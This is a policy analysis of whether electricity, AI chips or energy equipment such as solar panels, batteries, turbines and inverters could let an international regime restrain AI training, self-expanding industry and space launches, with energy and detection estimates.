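These figures assume that all the power goes into expansion, which leaves none for the project's intended use. If the long-distance project used half its power for computing, the supply would double in 21 days instead of 13, according to the equation with factories. If it used nine tenths, the supply would still double in under three months.

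### Why Binder prefers solar to reactors

Binder quickly sets aside most other energy sources. Wind and hydropower cannot grow large enough, and fossil fuels run into the limits already described. At the physical minimum, nuclear power could take days to weeks to generate the energy used to build it, about as long as solar. But he objects that fission needs large individual plants that take a long time to build. Fusion would probably need even larger ones and remains speculative.

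The delay formula shows that Binder's case against large plants depends heavily on how fast the economy grows. If the economy doubles every year, energy that a builder spends a year before a reactor first delivers power counts double. If it doubles every month, that energy counts about four thousand times as much. No reactor could produce enough to make up for that, whereas solar film starts producing power the morning after it is laid. In an economy that doubles only every year or two, builders would have much less reason to avoid reactors, which come out slightly ahead of solar with batteries on the 2030 costs. Binder's case is therefore strong only for the fastest expansion and does not predict what someone expanding more slowly would build.

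### From the power supply to the whole economy

Even if the power system could double in two weeks, industry might not. When Binder makes energy completely free in his 2017 tables, the economy's shortest doubling time falls only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel then limit growth. Faster growth would require redesigning all the other sectors, as he has done for solar power.

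Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and silicon chips, which have long supply chains and are hard to analyse from basic physics. Replying to a reader of the series under the name djbinder, he doubted that chips would be the bottleneck, because they make up a small share of the capital and producers can make up for long lead times by starting more of them, but he said he had not looked into it in detail. His reasoning works well enough for an economy that doubles every year. A modern chip spends about three months in the factory, which at that pace raises its effective cost by about a fifth. If the economy doubled every 16 days, the same three months would raise the cost nearly fiftyfold. Either chips would have to become much quicker to make, or the economy would have to grow more slowly than its power supply could.

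The solar power system depends slightly on chips, because its converters need silicon switches. Binder had to give up silicon carbide, the better material, because its crystals grow too slowly for such an economy. Using silicon instead made the converter core 2.7 times heavier.

The first stages of an industrial explosion would be much slower in any case. In Forethought's 2025 note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate about a year for the first doublings. They base this mainly on the output of American factories, but they also calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 worth of work a year would take five months. They raise this to between one and two years because the robots would also have to build new factories, then lower it to about a year to allow for cheap AI labour. At the end of their appendix, they give a more cautious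 estimate of "a few years".

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches almost the same answer, estimating that a fully automated economy would double in about a year, or closer to two if it gave up fossil fuels. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting their main method. Binder also expects a slow start, because today's economy has few of the machines that make other machines. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two more to double again.

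Growth could speed up from there. Judging from how costs have fallen in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If each doubling of the growth rate took three doublings of the robot population, a robot-run industry that started with a doubling time of one year could reach a doubling time of two to three weeks in just under six years. This assumes the trend holds at growth rates no industry has approached. Binder's solar design matters here mainly because it shows that the energy supply need not stop the acceleration partway.

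One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's note thought even this was too slow. Davidson and Hadshar took their limit of days or weeks from the fastest-breeding animals, and the commenter saw no reason why those animals should set a limit for superintelligent engineers. Binder points out that the fastest algae double in a couple of hours, but they cannot generate electricity or carry energy over long distances. Very small machines would face the same storage and transmission costs as larger ones. However, he cannot rule out that the energy supply would double every several days if these machines did all their work where the sunlight fell.

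Grilo (2026), reposting an interview with Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The criticism is fair, because the calculations assume that AI can do all physical work, and the solar design allows for decades of further engineering. The possibility still matters to a restraint regime, though, because the regime exists to stop whoever would try.

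### Does fast solar power escape control?

Binder does argue in his essay that an industrial explosion would be hard to stop, but on grounds other than solar power and storage. He writes that an automated economy "could be built almost anywhere" and that the profits would be enormous. If one American state banned the robots, its neighbours would take the business. If the United States and China both agreed to stop, they would still have to keep every other country from importing or developing robots and AI systems. This argument rests on temptation and the number of possible builders, so it would also apply to an economy that ran on coal.

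The solar calculation adds some support to the claim that an automated economy can be built almost anywhere. That claim requires energy to be available almost anywhere, and sunlight comes closer to this than oil, rivers or a strong grid. Because the on-site design has a short payback time, a builder also loses nothing by staying away from public power lines. Once the panels and batteries are in place, the builder's power is as hard to cut off as that of a solar farm on the high seas.

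A project that does not need a utility still needs someone to supply its first panels and batteries, or the factories that make them. A state could buy long-lived panels on the open market before anyone suspected a breach, and for a project of fixed size that may be enough. Expanding without outside help is much harder. Binder counts 36 industrial processes in the supply chain of his solar design, including aluminium smelting, plastics production and the manufacture of silicon switches. A builder cut off from suppliers would need all of them, along with the robots and chips to run them. Many of these plants are very large today, and nobody has shown how small a complete set could be.

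A builder who did have a complete set could grow very fast from a small base. Going from 10 MW to 1 GW takes between six and seven doublings. That would take about two months with the on-site design, which doubles in ten days, and about seven years with today's solar technology, which doubles in 13 months. Before the first doubling could begin, the builder would need the same robots and AI systems that Binder says the great powers would have to keep from other countries.

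## The view that energy helps only alongside control of chips and equipment

A builder who generates power on site still has to buy or make the machines that use it. The third view holds that it is better to control those machines, and that electricity is useful mainly as evidence of where they are and what they are doing. The argument is strongest for very large computation, because only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips.

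*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares the inputs to AI development on four properties. An input is detectable if outsiders can notice someone using a lot of it, and excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable if people can measure and verify the amount. Its supply chain is concentrated if few firms produce it and newcomers would struggle to join them.

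"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" rates chips high on four properties that make an input to AI easier to control, and rates data, algorithms and skilled staff lower on each. The properties are how easily the input can be detected, denied to users and measured, and how few companies supply it. A cluster of tens of thousands of chips needs a large building with a lot of power and cooling equipment. A chip that is working for one user cannot work for another at the same time, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one runs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture most of the world's advanced AI chips.

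Excludability is less useful to a restraint regime once chips are delivered, because other countries then lose most of their influence over who can use them. A cloud company can shut out a customer and a chipmaker can refuse a buyer, but a government that already has the chips in its own building can use them without anyone's permission.

### Electricity on the same four properties

Electricity use is fairly detectable, and it is part of what makes a large cluster detectable. But smelters and paper mills also draw power day and night, so heavy power use is weaker evidence of an AI project than a purchase of ten thousand AI chips, which few buyers want for anything except AI.

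A limit on power only loosely limits computation, even though meters measure electricity precisely. If new chips did ten times as much work per watt, a site held to 10 MW could do the work of 100,000 H100s instead of 10,000. The regime would have to keep lowering its limit as chips improved, and the parties would have to agree to each reduction.

A utility can deny electricity to a customer who depends on it, but not to one with enough solar panels and batteries. Electricity's greatest weakness as a point of control is that its supply is spread across many producers and energy sources. Even OPEC, the best-known group of energy exporters, supplies only about a third of the world's oil, and oil is one of many ways to generate power.

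### Where power data helps

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) helps show what electricity can add to chip controls. It starts from the principle that any place with enough computing capacity to break an agreement must be under a control regime. This creates three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, making sure that newly made chips go only to those sites, and finding chips already hidden elsewhere. The paper calls the first task preventing "escape", and a declared data centre that runs a forbidden job counts as an escape even if no chips leave the site.

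Power data helps most at monitored sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to account for a site's computation using power meters and other sensors. The operator declares what the chips have been used for, and inspectors rerun some of the declared work on machines they trust. They then check whether the declared jobs add up to the total computation estimated from the sensor readings. If the jobs account for only 80% of it, the operator has to explain the rest. The method still has unsolved technical problems, including how to estimate the power a given job should use. Without a good estimate, an operator might hide forbidden work by claiming that permitted work was less efficient than it was.

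Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that switching the machines off, the last resort in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, would remain reliable. Under the treaty, all chips would already be in monitored facilities, where the operator can cut the power to every machine from a single point.

Power data hardly helps to track newly made chips, because a chip in a crate draws no power. The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare rely on measures such as export controls, production records and factory inspections, and none lists power monitoring for this purpose.

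Five of the eight would monitor power use to look for hidden sites. This complements satellite images, since a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. But it misses operators who generate their own power, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that policies encouraging data centres to do so could make this normal.

### Why chip supply may stay controllable for longer

As algorithms improve, a violator needs a smaller cluster, and hidden sites become harder to find because small buildings are much more common and have fewer distinguishing features. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to get much worse below about 10 MW.

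They think control over chip supply would hold up better. An inspector can follow a chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation whether it is going to a cluster of 100,000 chips or 100. If a factory refused such tracking, the regime would halt its production. That is feasible for now because so few factories matter. The most advanced chips need ASML's machines, TSMC's plants and high-bandwidth memory that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce.

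A violator could try to build a secret chip factory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this impossible today for frontier chips, though it may become possible once simpler chips are good enough. They argue that even then, the factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. If no new chips go missing, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

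Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that controls on chip supply do not stop working at any particular cluster size, which seems a little too optimistic. The world has about 20 million frontier AI chips. If thieves or smugglers diverted one in a thousand, they would have 20,000. That would matter little if a violation took 100,000 chips, but if it took 1,000, the diverted chips could equip twenty violators. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that theft during transport becomes more useful as the number of chips required falls. They also leave out consumer graphics cards, while noting that new training methods could make these usable. Their ranking still looks right, because a leak of 20,000 chips from tracked factories would be much easier to notice than a hidden cluster of 1,000.

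Chip controls are less obviously useful against self-expanding industry or ventures in space. Robots and factories need chips, but nobody has shown that they need many of the most advanced ones. A regime meant to slow these projects by controlling their supplies would have to monitor another kind of equipment, and power equipment is an obvious candidate because every project needs it.

### The makers of energy equipment

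If electricity generation spreads to millions of sites, control might move from power stations to the factories that make solar panels and batteries. The International Energy Agency's *Energy Technology Perspectives 2026* estimates that China has over 85% of world manufacturing capacity for solar equipment and about 80% for lithium-ion batteries, weighting each production step by its value. China's share is higher for some steps, at 95% for the silicon wafers in solar cells and 97% for the materials in battery anodes.

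The IEA also examined what would happen if China, the largest exporter, stopped exporting. In most of the supply chains it studied, factories elsewhere could in theory meet most of the demand outside China for the finished product. But every chain had at least one earlier step where they could meet less than a quarter of demand. The agency expects no major change in this pattern before 2030. If China stopped exporting key battery materials that year, up to two thirds of battery-cell production in other countries might have to stop.

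China's government therefore has considerable power over other countries' supplies. Individual companies have much less, since the largest firm holds only 5 to 20% of capacity for most of these technologies. Manufacturers also have little reason to ask how customers will use the equipment, because they have so much spare capacity. According to the IEA's *The market value of key energy technologies reached record levels in 2025* (2026), capacity in 2024 was more than double world demand for solar equipment and more than triple for battery cells.

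Control over solar panels would also be one-sided in a regime among rival countries, because China could refuse to supply a violator abroad but nobody could use panels to restrain China. Control over chips might partly offset this, since the most critical steps in making advanced chips take place outside China, in Taiwan, the Netherlands and a few other places. Each side would then depend on something the other could withhold, but only until one of them learned to make what it had been buying.

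Gas turbine production, like chip production, is concentrated in a few firms. BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* counts 26 manufacturers, but GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries hold about 66% of capacity and should have about 70% by 2030. Suppliers of turbine blades and large forgings are already limiting how many turbines can be built.

The queue for gas turbines is also long. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) reports backlogs of 116 GW at GE Vernova, where deliveries now run to 2031, 69 GW at Siemens Energy and 35 GW of large turbines at Mitsubishi. GE Vernova expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger* (2026). BloombergNEF's figures imply that the three firms can build about 44 GW a year, so their combined backlog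 of 220 GW is roughly five years of work. A Mitsubishi executive also put delivery time at roughly five years in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026).

A developer who wants turbines soon must therefore order from one of a few sellers and wait, which gives the sellers' governments plenty of time to ask questions. This scrutiny would work less well against China, where the big makers operate partly through joint ventures. Global Energy Monitor, which tracks power plants, finds that GE Vernova supplies 39% of the turbines for gas plants under construction there, directly or through a venture with Harbin Electric. The queue also may not last, because BloombergNEF warns that weaker demand from AI could leave the industry with too many factories.

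Turbines would be much easier to track than solar panels. A steady gigawatt takes two or three of the largest gas turbines, or about ten million ordinary 500-watt panels producing a fifth of their rated output on average. The table compares both kinds of equipment with chips and electricity. Sastry and colleagues rate chips high throughout; the remark about delivery and the other two columns are extensions of their scheme.

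| Property | AI chips | Electricity | Energy equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High for large clusters | Fairly high for large grid loads, though the purpose is unclear; lower off the grid | High for turbines and large solar farms; low for panels and batteries in ordinary trade |
| Excludability | High before delivery, low afterwards | High for grid customers, low for those who generate their own | High before delivery; afterwards turbines still need fuel, but panels do not |
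| Quantifiability | High | High for energy, approximate for computation | High, since each unit has a rated output |
| Supply chain concentration | High, by firm | Low | Panels and batteries: high by country, low by firm. Turbines: high by firm |

### Inverters and remote control

Inverters might allow control to continue after equipment is delivered. They convert the direct current from panels and batteries into the alternating current that grids and most machines use. Modern inverters run on software, and many connect to the internet so that owners can monitor them and manufacturers can send updates. Someone who can change the software through that connection could also stop the inverter, making the panels behind it useless until the owner repaired or replaced it.

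The IEA warns that growing digitalisation exposes the control systems of energy equipment to cyberattacks, which could affect whole distribution grids. This is good evidence that connected equipment is vulnerable, but much weaker evidence that a manufacturer could stop a site whose owner expected the attempt. The owner could disconnect the site's inverters from the internet, rewrite their software or test them for hidden radios before relying on them. A secret shutdown command might work once, but the owner would then look for others.

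A regime could instead require inverters that stop working unless several countries regularly renew their permission to run. Some proposals for AI chips use such licences, which can't be evaded by disconnecting the device. But an inverter is far simpler than an AI chip, so a state could more easily build its own without the licence requirement. A site built from scratch could even do without standard inverters, since computer chips run on direct current, though it would still need converters to supply the right voltage. Governments would also be reluctant to install a device that foreign powers could use to cut off electricity to their hospitals.

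### Equipment that is already installed

Without remote control, a ban on sales affects only future supply. The IEA notes that a shortage of new solar panels does not reduce the output of existing ones, whereas a fuel embargo soon affects power stations that burn fuel. A state with 500 GW of ordinary long-lived panels, producing a fifth of that on average, could run a 1 GW project by diverting 1% of their output. It would not need to buy anything, so equipment controls would neither prevent the project nor warn other governments about it.

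Chip controls have the same weakness on a smaller scale. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million AI chips have no known owner. This weakness will fade within several years as those chips fail or become outdated, provided that the regime can keep new ones from their owners. Solar panels would keep working long after that.

### Factories that could end the concentration

China's lead in solar equipment comes largely from lower costs. The IEA attributes it to large factories, experience, integrated supply chains, cheap inputs and years of government support. In the early stages of solar manufacturing, differences in energy and labour costs explain about 65% of the cost gap between China and Europe. India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East could in principle already make polysilicon and wafers about as cheaply as China. A state that cared more about independence than price could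 build its own industry now, and robots would remove much of the labour cost.

Restricting exports would encourage other countries to try to build separate supply chains. Sastry and colleagues list such attempts among the risks of controlling chips, and a country that had lost access to Chinese batteries would have an equally strong reason to make its own. Export restrictions are most useful when governments save them for serious breaches, since each use gives other countries another reason to prepare for the next.

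The concentration in chips should be harder to undo because it depends more on rare technical skill. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the chip supply chain to stay concentrated "in the coming years", but that forecast is too short-term to tell us much about a pause lasting a century. It also doesn't address how fast a state could reproduce those machines once it had AI systems able to do most of the engineers' work. A restraint regime would be dealing with states that had such systems from the start.

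## How much power the restrained projects would need

All three views assume that the projects worth postponing would use a lot of power. Today they would, but some of the reasons are temporary. Sending a kilogram to another star at a given speed takes a minimum amount of energy that better engineering can't reduce, whereas the energy needed to train an AI model of a given ability falls every year.

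### Computation

Nvidia rates a server with eight H100 chips at up to 10.2 kW, so 100,000 of the chips draw about 130 MW at full load. Other estimates are close. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, or 120 MW for 100,000. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis needed 139 MW in September 2024, when it had the capacity of 100,000 H100s. Cooling and other building equipment add another 20 to 50%.

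By late 2026 the largest site, Colossus 2, also in Memphis, was about nine times as big. Epoch AI puts it at 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Such figures come from satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch AI says in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that about one in five of its power estimates is probably wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. It expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, all the world's AI data centres had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, equal to a little under 1% of the average world electricity supply.

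Since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. These trends imply that computing per watt at the largest sites grows by about 43% a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds nearly the same rate for individual chips. Scher and Thiergart use a faster rate of about 60% a year, but 40% seems the better guide because both the chip data and the site data support it.

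Better training methods save more power than better chips do. Scher and Thiergart estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for training by a factor of three each year. Aigazine, a news site, reports two higher estimates from 2025. Ho and colleagues put the yearly factor at three to eight, and Scher puts it at around ten, with wide error bars. Even the low figure is uncertain, because it depends on how well the older model in the comparison was tuned.

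The gains from chips and algorithms multiply. If each year chips improve by a factor of 1.4 and algorithms by a factor of 3, the power needed to train the same model in the same time falls by a factor of 4.2 a year. The table starts from a training run that needs 130 MW today.

| Years from now | Algorithms improve 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 MW | 130 MW | 130 MW |
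| 1 | 31 MW | 15 MW | 9 MW |
| 2 | 7 MW | 1.8 MW | 660 kW |
| 3 | 1.8 MW | 220 kW | 47 kW |
| 5 | 100 kW | 3 kW | 0.2 kW |

The bottom row is doubtful because it assumes that efficiency keeps improving tenfold a year. At that rate, a run that now takes 100,000 chips would need less power after five years than one H100 uses today, and the trend will probably slow well before then. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the run's power use would fall below 10 MW, where outside detection becomes difficult, in less than two years.

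The largest projects still use more power every year, because their owners use efficiency gains to build more capable systems. Scher and Thiergart call this the performance effect. A company with a million chips benefits from a better algorithm as much as a company with a thousand, so it can stay ahead by keeping all its chips in use. Epoch AI finds that the computation in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of four to five each year. Power demand grew more slowly because chips became more efficient and runs became longer, but it still rose by a factor of 2.2 each year. Epoch expects the largest runs of 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 GW.

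Under a restraint regime, where everyone else stops at an agreed level of ability, a violator would need a cluster just large enough to pass that level, rather than the largest in the world. The size required falls every year.

Power is a better guide when the parties want to limit the amount of computing itself, as they might if they feared the creation of vast numbers of digital minds. Colossus 2 uses about 0.84 kW per H100-equivalent. At that rate, if each AI worker needed one H100-equivalent, a billion workers would need about 840 GW, nearly a quarter of the world's electricity. Ten years of chip improvement at 40% a year would reduce that to 29 GW, and better algorithms would reduce it further. However, a project might use the improved chips to run more workers instead, and 840 GW would then be enough for 29 billion.

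A project that needs a lot of power can spread its demand across many sites. Scher and Thiergart imagine a violator splitting a run on 100,000 chips among 20 data centres of about 6 MW each. They think a state would accept this even if it raised the cost by 30%. Researchers at Epoch AI have sketched a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although they expect companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Companies with nothing to hide have little reason to accept the extra cost and trouble, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a violator would do.

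### How much further chips could improve

Physics sets a minimum for the energy that ordinary computing uses, but it is extremely low. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J per bit.

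An H100 can perform about 1.4 × 10¹² operations on 16-bit numbers per joule. Each operation therefore uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ J, enough to erase 250 million bits at Landauer's limit. But even a single multiplication erases many bits, because it passes through many logic gates that discard information. If an operation erases a thousand bits, which is only a rough guess, today's chips use about 250,000 times the minimum energy. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, closing that gap would take 37 years, and the work of 100,000 H100s would then need only about 300 W.

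Nobody knows how close to the limit engineers can get. Real circuits need extra energy to keep signals distinct from random noise and to move data along wires, so progress might stop far above it. But the limit applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough of its intermediate results to run its steps backwards, could in principle use less energy. It would have to run slowly, and nobody has built a large one. Cooling the chips lowers the limit, but on Earth the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the chips save.

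Even if the energy per operation is known, the number of operations a given ability requires is also uncertain. The human brain runs on about 20 W, so human-level thought does not require a kilowatt. At 20 W each, a billion AI workers would need 20 GW instead of 840 GW. An agreement that relied on computing's current power use would depend on the limits of current engineering, which AI systems able to do engineers' work might overcome quickly.

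### Industrial expansion

Making machinery takes roughly 50 MJ per kilogram, including mining, refining and shaping the materials. Plain steel takes less and aluminium takes more. A million tonnes of machinery, about the weight of 700,000 cars, takes 5 × 10¹⁶ J. Making that much in a year requires an average of 1.6 GW.

The power that a self-expanding industry needs depends on its size and its speed. If its machines have a total mass M, take e joules per kilogram to build, and double in number over a time T, then the power needed for expansion alone is

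P = e × M × ln 2 / T

Building enough machines to double a stock of a million tonnes in a year would take 1.1 GW at the start of the year and 2.2 GW at the end. With a doubling time of one month, the starting figure would be 13 GW. Running the machines takes additional energy. If the yearly doublings continued, the industry would add about a billion tonnes in its eleventh year and need an average of 1.6 TW to build them, nearly half the world's present electricity supply.

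An expansion could begin with much less power. A thousand tonnes of machines that double every year need only about 1 MW at first, and they take ten years to become a million tonnes. If they doubled every month, they would need 13 MW from the start, which would be easier for outsiders to notice. But they would also reach a million tonnes in ten months, leaving less time to respond.

Better technology cannot greatly reduce the energy needed to produce each kilogram of metal. Iron and aluminium ores contain the metal combined with oxygen, and separating the two takes at least about 7 MJ per kilogram of iron or 29 MJ per kilogram of aluminium. After decades of effort, the best plants still use only slightly less than twice that minimum. A plant can get closer by recovering more of its heat and controlling its furnaces more precisely, but the extra equipment also takes energy to build.

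Some materials leave more room for savings. The reactions that turn copper sulphide into copper release energy overall, but miners must dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. Titanium producers use far more energy than the chemistry requires, and every attempt to replace their process has failed. Recycling avoids most of the chemical work, since scrap is already metal. But recycling helps an economy of constant size much more than one that doubles every year, because melting down existing machines doesn't provide enough metal to double their number.

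Using less material is probably the best way to save energy. Other machines, like Binder's thin solar panels, might do the same work with much less material. The chemical minimum applies to each kilogram, not to each unit of output. A limit on power would therefore restrict how many tonnes of machinery someone could add each year, but only loosely restrict what the machinery could do.

### Ventures in space

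Leaving the Earth takes little energy. A kilogram needs at least 63 MJ to escape the Earth's gravity, about as much electricity as a home in a rich country uses in 17 hours. A perfectly efficient launcher could launch a million tonnes a year using 2 GW. Rockets need at least several times as much, because they burn much of their fuel to lift the rest. They also get their energy from fuels such as methane and kerosene, so a limit on electricity would not restrict them unless their fuel was made with electricity.

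Reaching other stars quickly takes far more. The kinetic energy of a mass m at a speed v close to that of light, c, is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

At half the speed of light, γ is about 1.155, so one kilogram has a kinetic energy of about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ J, or 0.44 gigawatt-years. A large, one-gigawatt power plant would have to run for more than five months to launch one kilogram at that speed, even with no energy losses.

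*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates what it would take to send self-copying probes to every galaxy they could still reach in an expanding universe. The paper is about why nobody has seen any aliens, and argues that spreading between galaxies would be easy for an advanced civilisation. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself and anything else it needs on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the replicator weighs 30 grams, partly by analogy with acorns, which weigh about a gram and grow into trees.

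A fixed launcher, such as a very long magnetic gun, accelerates the probes and wastes half the energy. Most of the probes then need rockets to slow down at their destination, and the fuel for braking can weigh far more than the replicator. The table shows the four cases in the paper. The launch times assume that collectors around the Sun turn a third of its light into usable power.

| How the probe brakes | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Kinetic energy of each probe | Number of probes | Time to power all the launches |
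|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 4.9 × 10²⁰ J | 231 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 9.0 × 10²⁰ J | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ J | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ J | 165 billion | 24 minutes |

The paper lists a kinetic energy ten times the one in the last row, but its total matches the smaller figure. Probes without rockets rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down, so they suit only the most distant galaxies.

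The launch times are short because the Sun is so powerful. A single probe with a fission rocket would have as much kinetic energy as the whole world uses in about ten months. The fleet of fusion probes would need as much energy as the world uses in 2.4 billion years at the present rate, not counting launch losses. The times also depend heavily on the 30-gram replicator, which nobody knows how to build. With a 500-tonne replicator, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as an upper limit, the launches would take between about 750 and 11,400 years.

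Armstrong and Sandberg propose taking Mercury apart to build the collectors. Machines would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface and use a tenth of the power to throw material into space, which takes about 9 MJ per kilogram. Half of the planet's mass would go into collectors, and each batch would take five years to make and put in place. New collectors would send power back to Mercury to speed up the work. On these assumptions, the whole planet would be gone in just over 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

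The first square kilometre of solar collectors on Mercury matters most to a restraint regime. Sunlight there is so strong that, on Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, it would produce about 3 GW. In five years, that power could lift about 5 million tonnes of material, enough for some 670 square kilometres of new collectors. Six rounds of growth at that rate would surround the Sun. So a project that eventually used a third of the Sun's output would begin with no more power than a few big power plants supply, and that power would be generated on Mercury.

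Launching that first array would take a tiny share of the energy used on Earth. If it weighed 4 kg per square metre, about the same as the later collectors, its mass would be 4,000 tonnes. Lifting that much out of the Earth's gravity takes at least as much energy as a 1 GW plant produces in three days. Rocket losses, the landing on Mercury and the first factories would add a great deal, but probably not enough to make the project one of the Earth's largest energy users.

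Probes to nearby stars could also need much less energy if their owners accepted a longer journey. Stopping a fission-powered probe from half the speed of light takes about a million kilograms of launch mass for each kilogram delivered. By Armstrong and Sandberg's formula, stopping it from a tenth of the speed of light takes only 12 or 13 kilograms. A one-tonne probe launched at that speed would have a kinetic energy of 14 gigawatt-years and could deliver about 80 kg to the nearest star in about 42 years. At 1% of the speed of light, the energy falls to what a 1 GW plant produces in 52 days, but the journey takes more than four centuries. Other powers might overtake a probe this slow with a faster one if they noticed the launch and were willing to break the pause too.

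### Which projects must stay large users of energy

Fast launches to other stars are the projects most firmly tied to a large energy supply, because mass and speed fix the minimum energy needed. Accelerating anything heavy to half the speed of light requires an enormous source of power. But anyone attempting this on a large scale will probably already have energy collectors in space, so limits on energy use on Earth would have to stop the earlier steps.

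On Earth, an energy limit would probably work best on self-expanding industry. If making machinery takes 50 MJ per kilogram, a site held to 1 GW could add at most about 630,000 tonnes of it a year. If every process used half as much energy, which is close to the chemical minimum for iron and aluminium, the site could still add only about 1.3 million tonnes a year. Its growth could not keep accelerating while the limit held. It is uncertain how much a tonne of better-designed machinery could do.

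Computing at the largest possible scale ranks third. It will probably keep using a very large amount of power for as long as people want all the computing they can get, but this depends more on demand than on physics. A site limited to 1 GW could do about 29 times as much computing after ten years if chips keep improving at the present rate.

Small first steps into space need much less energy. Sending a few thousand tonnes of equipment to another planet, or launching one slow probe, would take a moderate amount, and much of it could come from rocket fuel instead of the grid. These projects could still be among the hardest to reverse.

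Reaching a particular level of AI ability may take hundreds of megawatts the first time, but the same result could need less than 10 MW a few years later. There is no known physical reason for the decline to stop there.

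## Whether a large energy user can be seen

However efficient a project is, nearly all the energy it uses turns into heat, which has to leave the site and warms the surroundings. A data centre that draws 10 MW of electricity gives off 10 MW of heat, because chips store none of the energy they use. Factories store some energy in the metal they produce, but most of the energy used to make machinery still escapes as heat.

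The heat from computing is very concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten put the footprint of a 10 MW data centre at about 2,000 square metres, so each square metre gives off 5 kW, about 25 times the average sunlight at a sunny site. The operator needs large cooling equipment to remove this heat. The equipment is usually outside the building, and analysts mostly look for it.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) sorts detection methods partly by how much access the suspected country must grant. Satellites need almost none, aircraft need permission to enter its airspace, and obtaining electricity records requires the cooperation of a utility there.

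### Images of cooling equipment and substations

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts recognise AI data centres in satellite images. They look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a substation, since warehouses and factories rarely have all of these together. They then count the cooling units, measure the fans and estimate how much heat each unit can remove:

power for computing = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

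The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Multiplying the result by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or 1.4 for others, gives the site's total power.

At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI's analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit gave almost exactly the same figure. Most estimates are less precise. When Epoch AI compared its model's estimates with other evidence, they fell between 77% and 118% of the reference values. The analysts had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so errors at new sites could be larger. Misidentifying the equipment can also cause large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and arrived at 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

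Errors of this kind matter little if the aim is only to detect a gigawatt project, but they matter more if an agreement caps the megawatts per site, because images alone could not prove that a site was 20% over its limit.

Satellite images are especially useful during construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Free images with a resolution of ten metres showed the ground being broken in October 2024. The developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

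Most data centres take between 18 and 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so a new site could give other powers a year or more of warning. Converting an existing building can be much faster. xAI says it set up the first phase of Colossus 1 inside a former appliance factory in about four months. Analysts watching for cleared land would have missed it.

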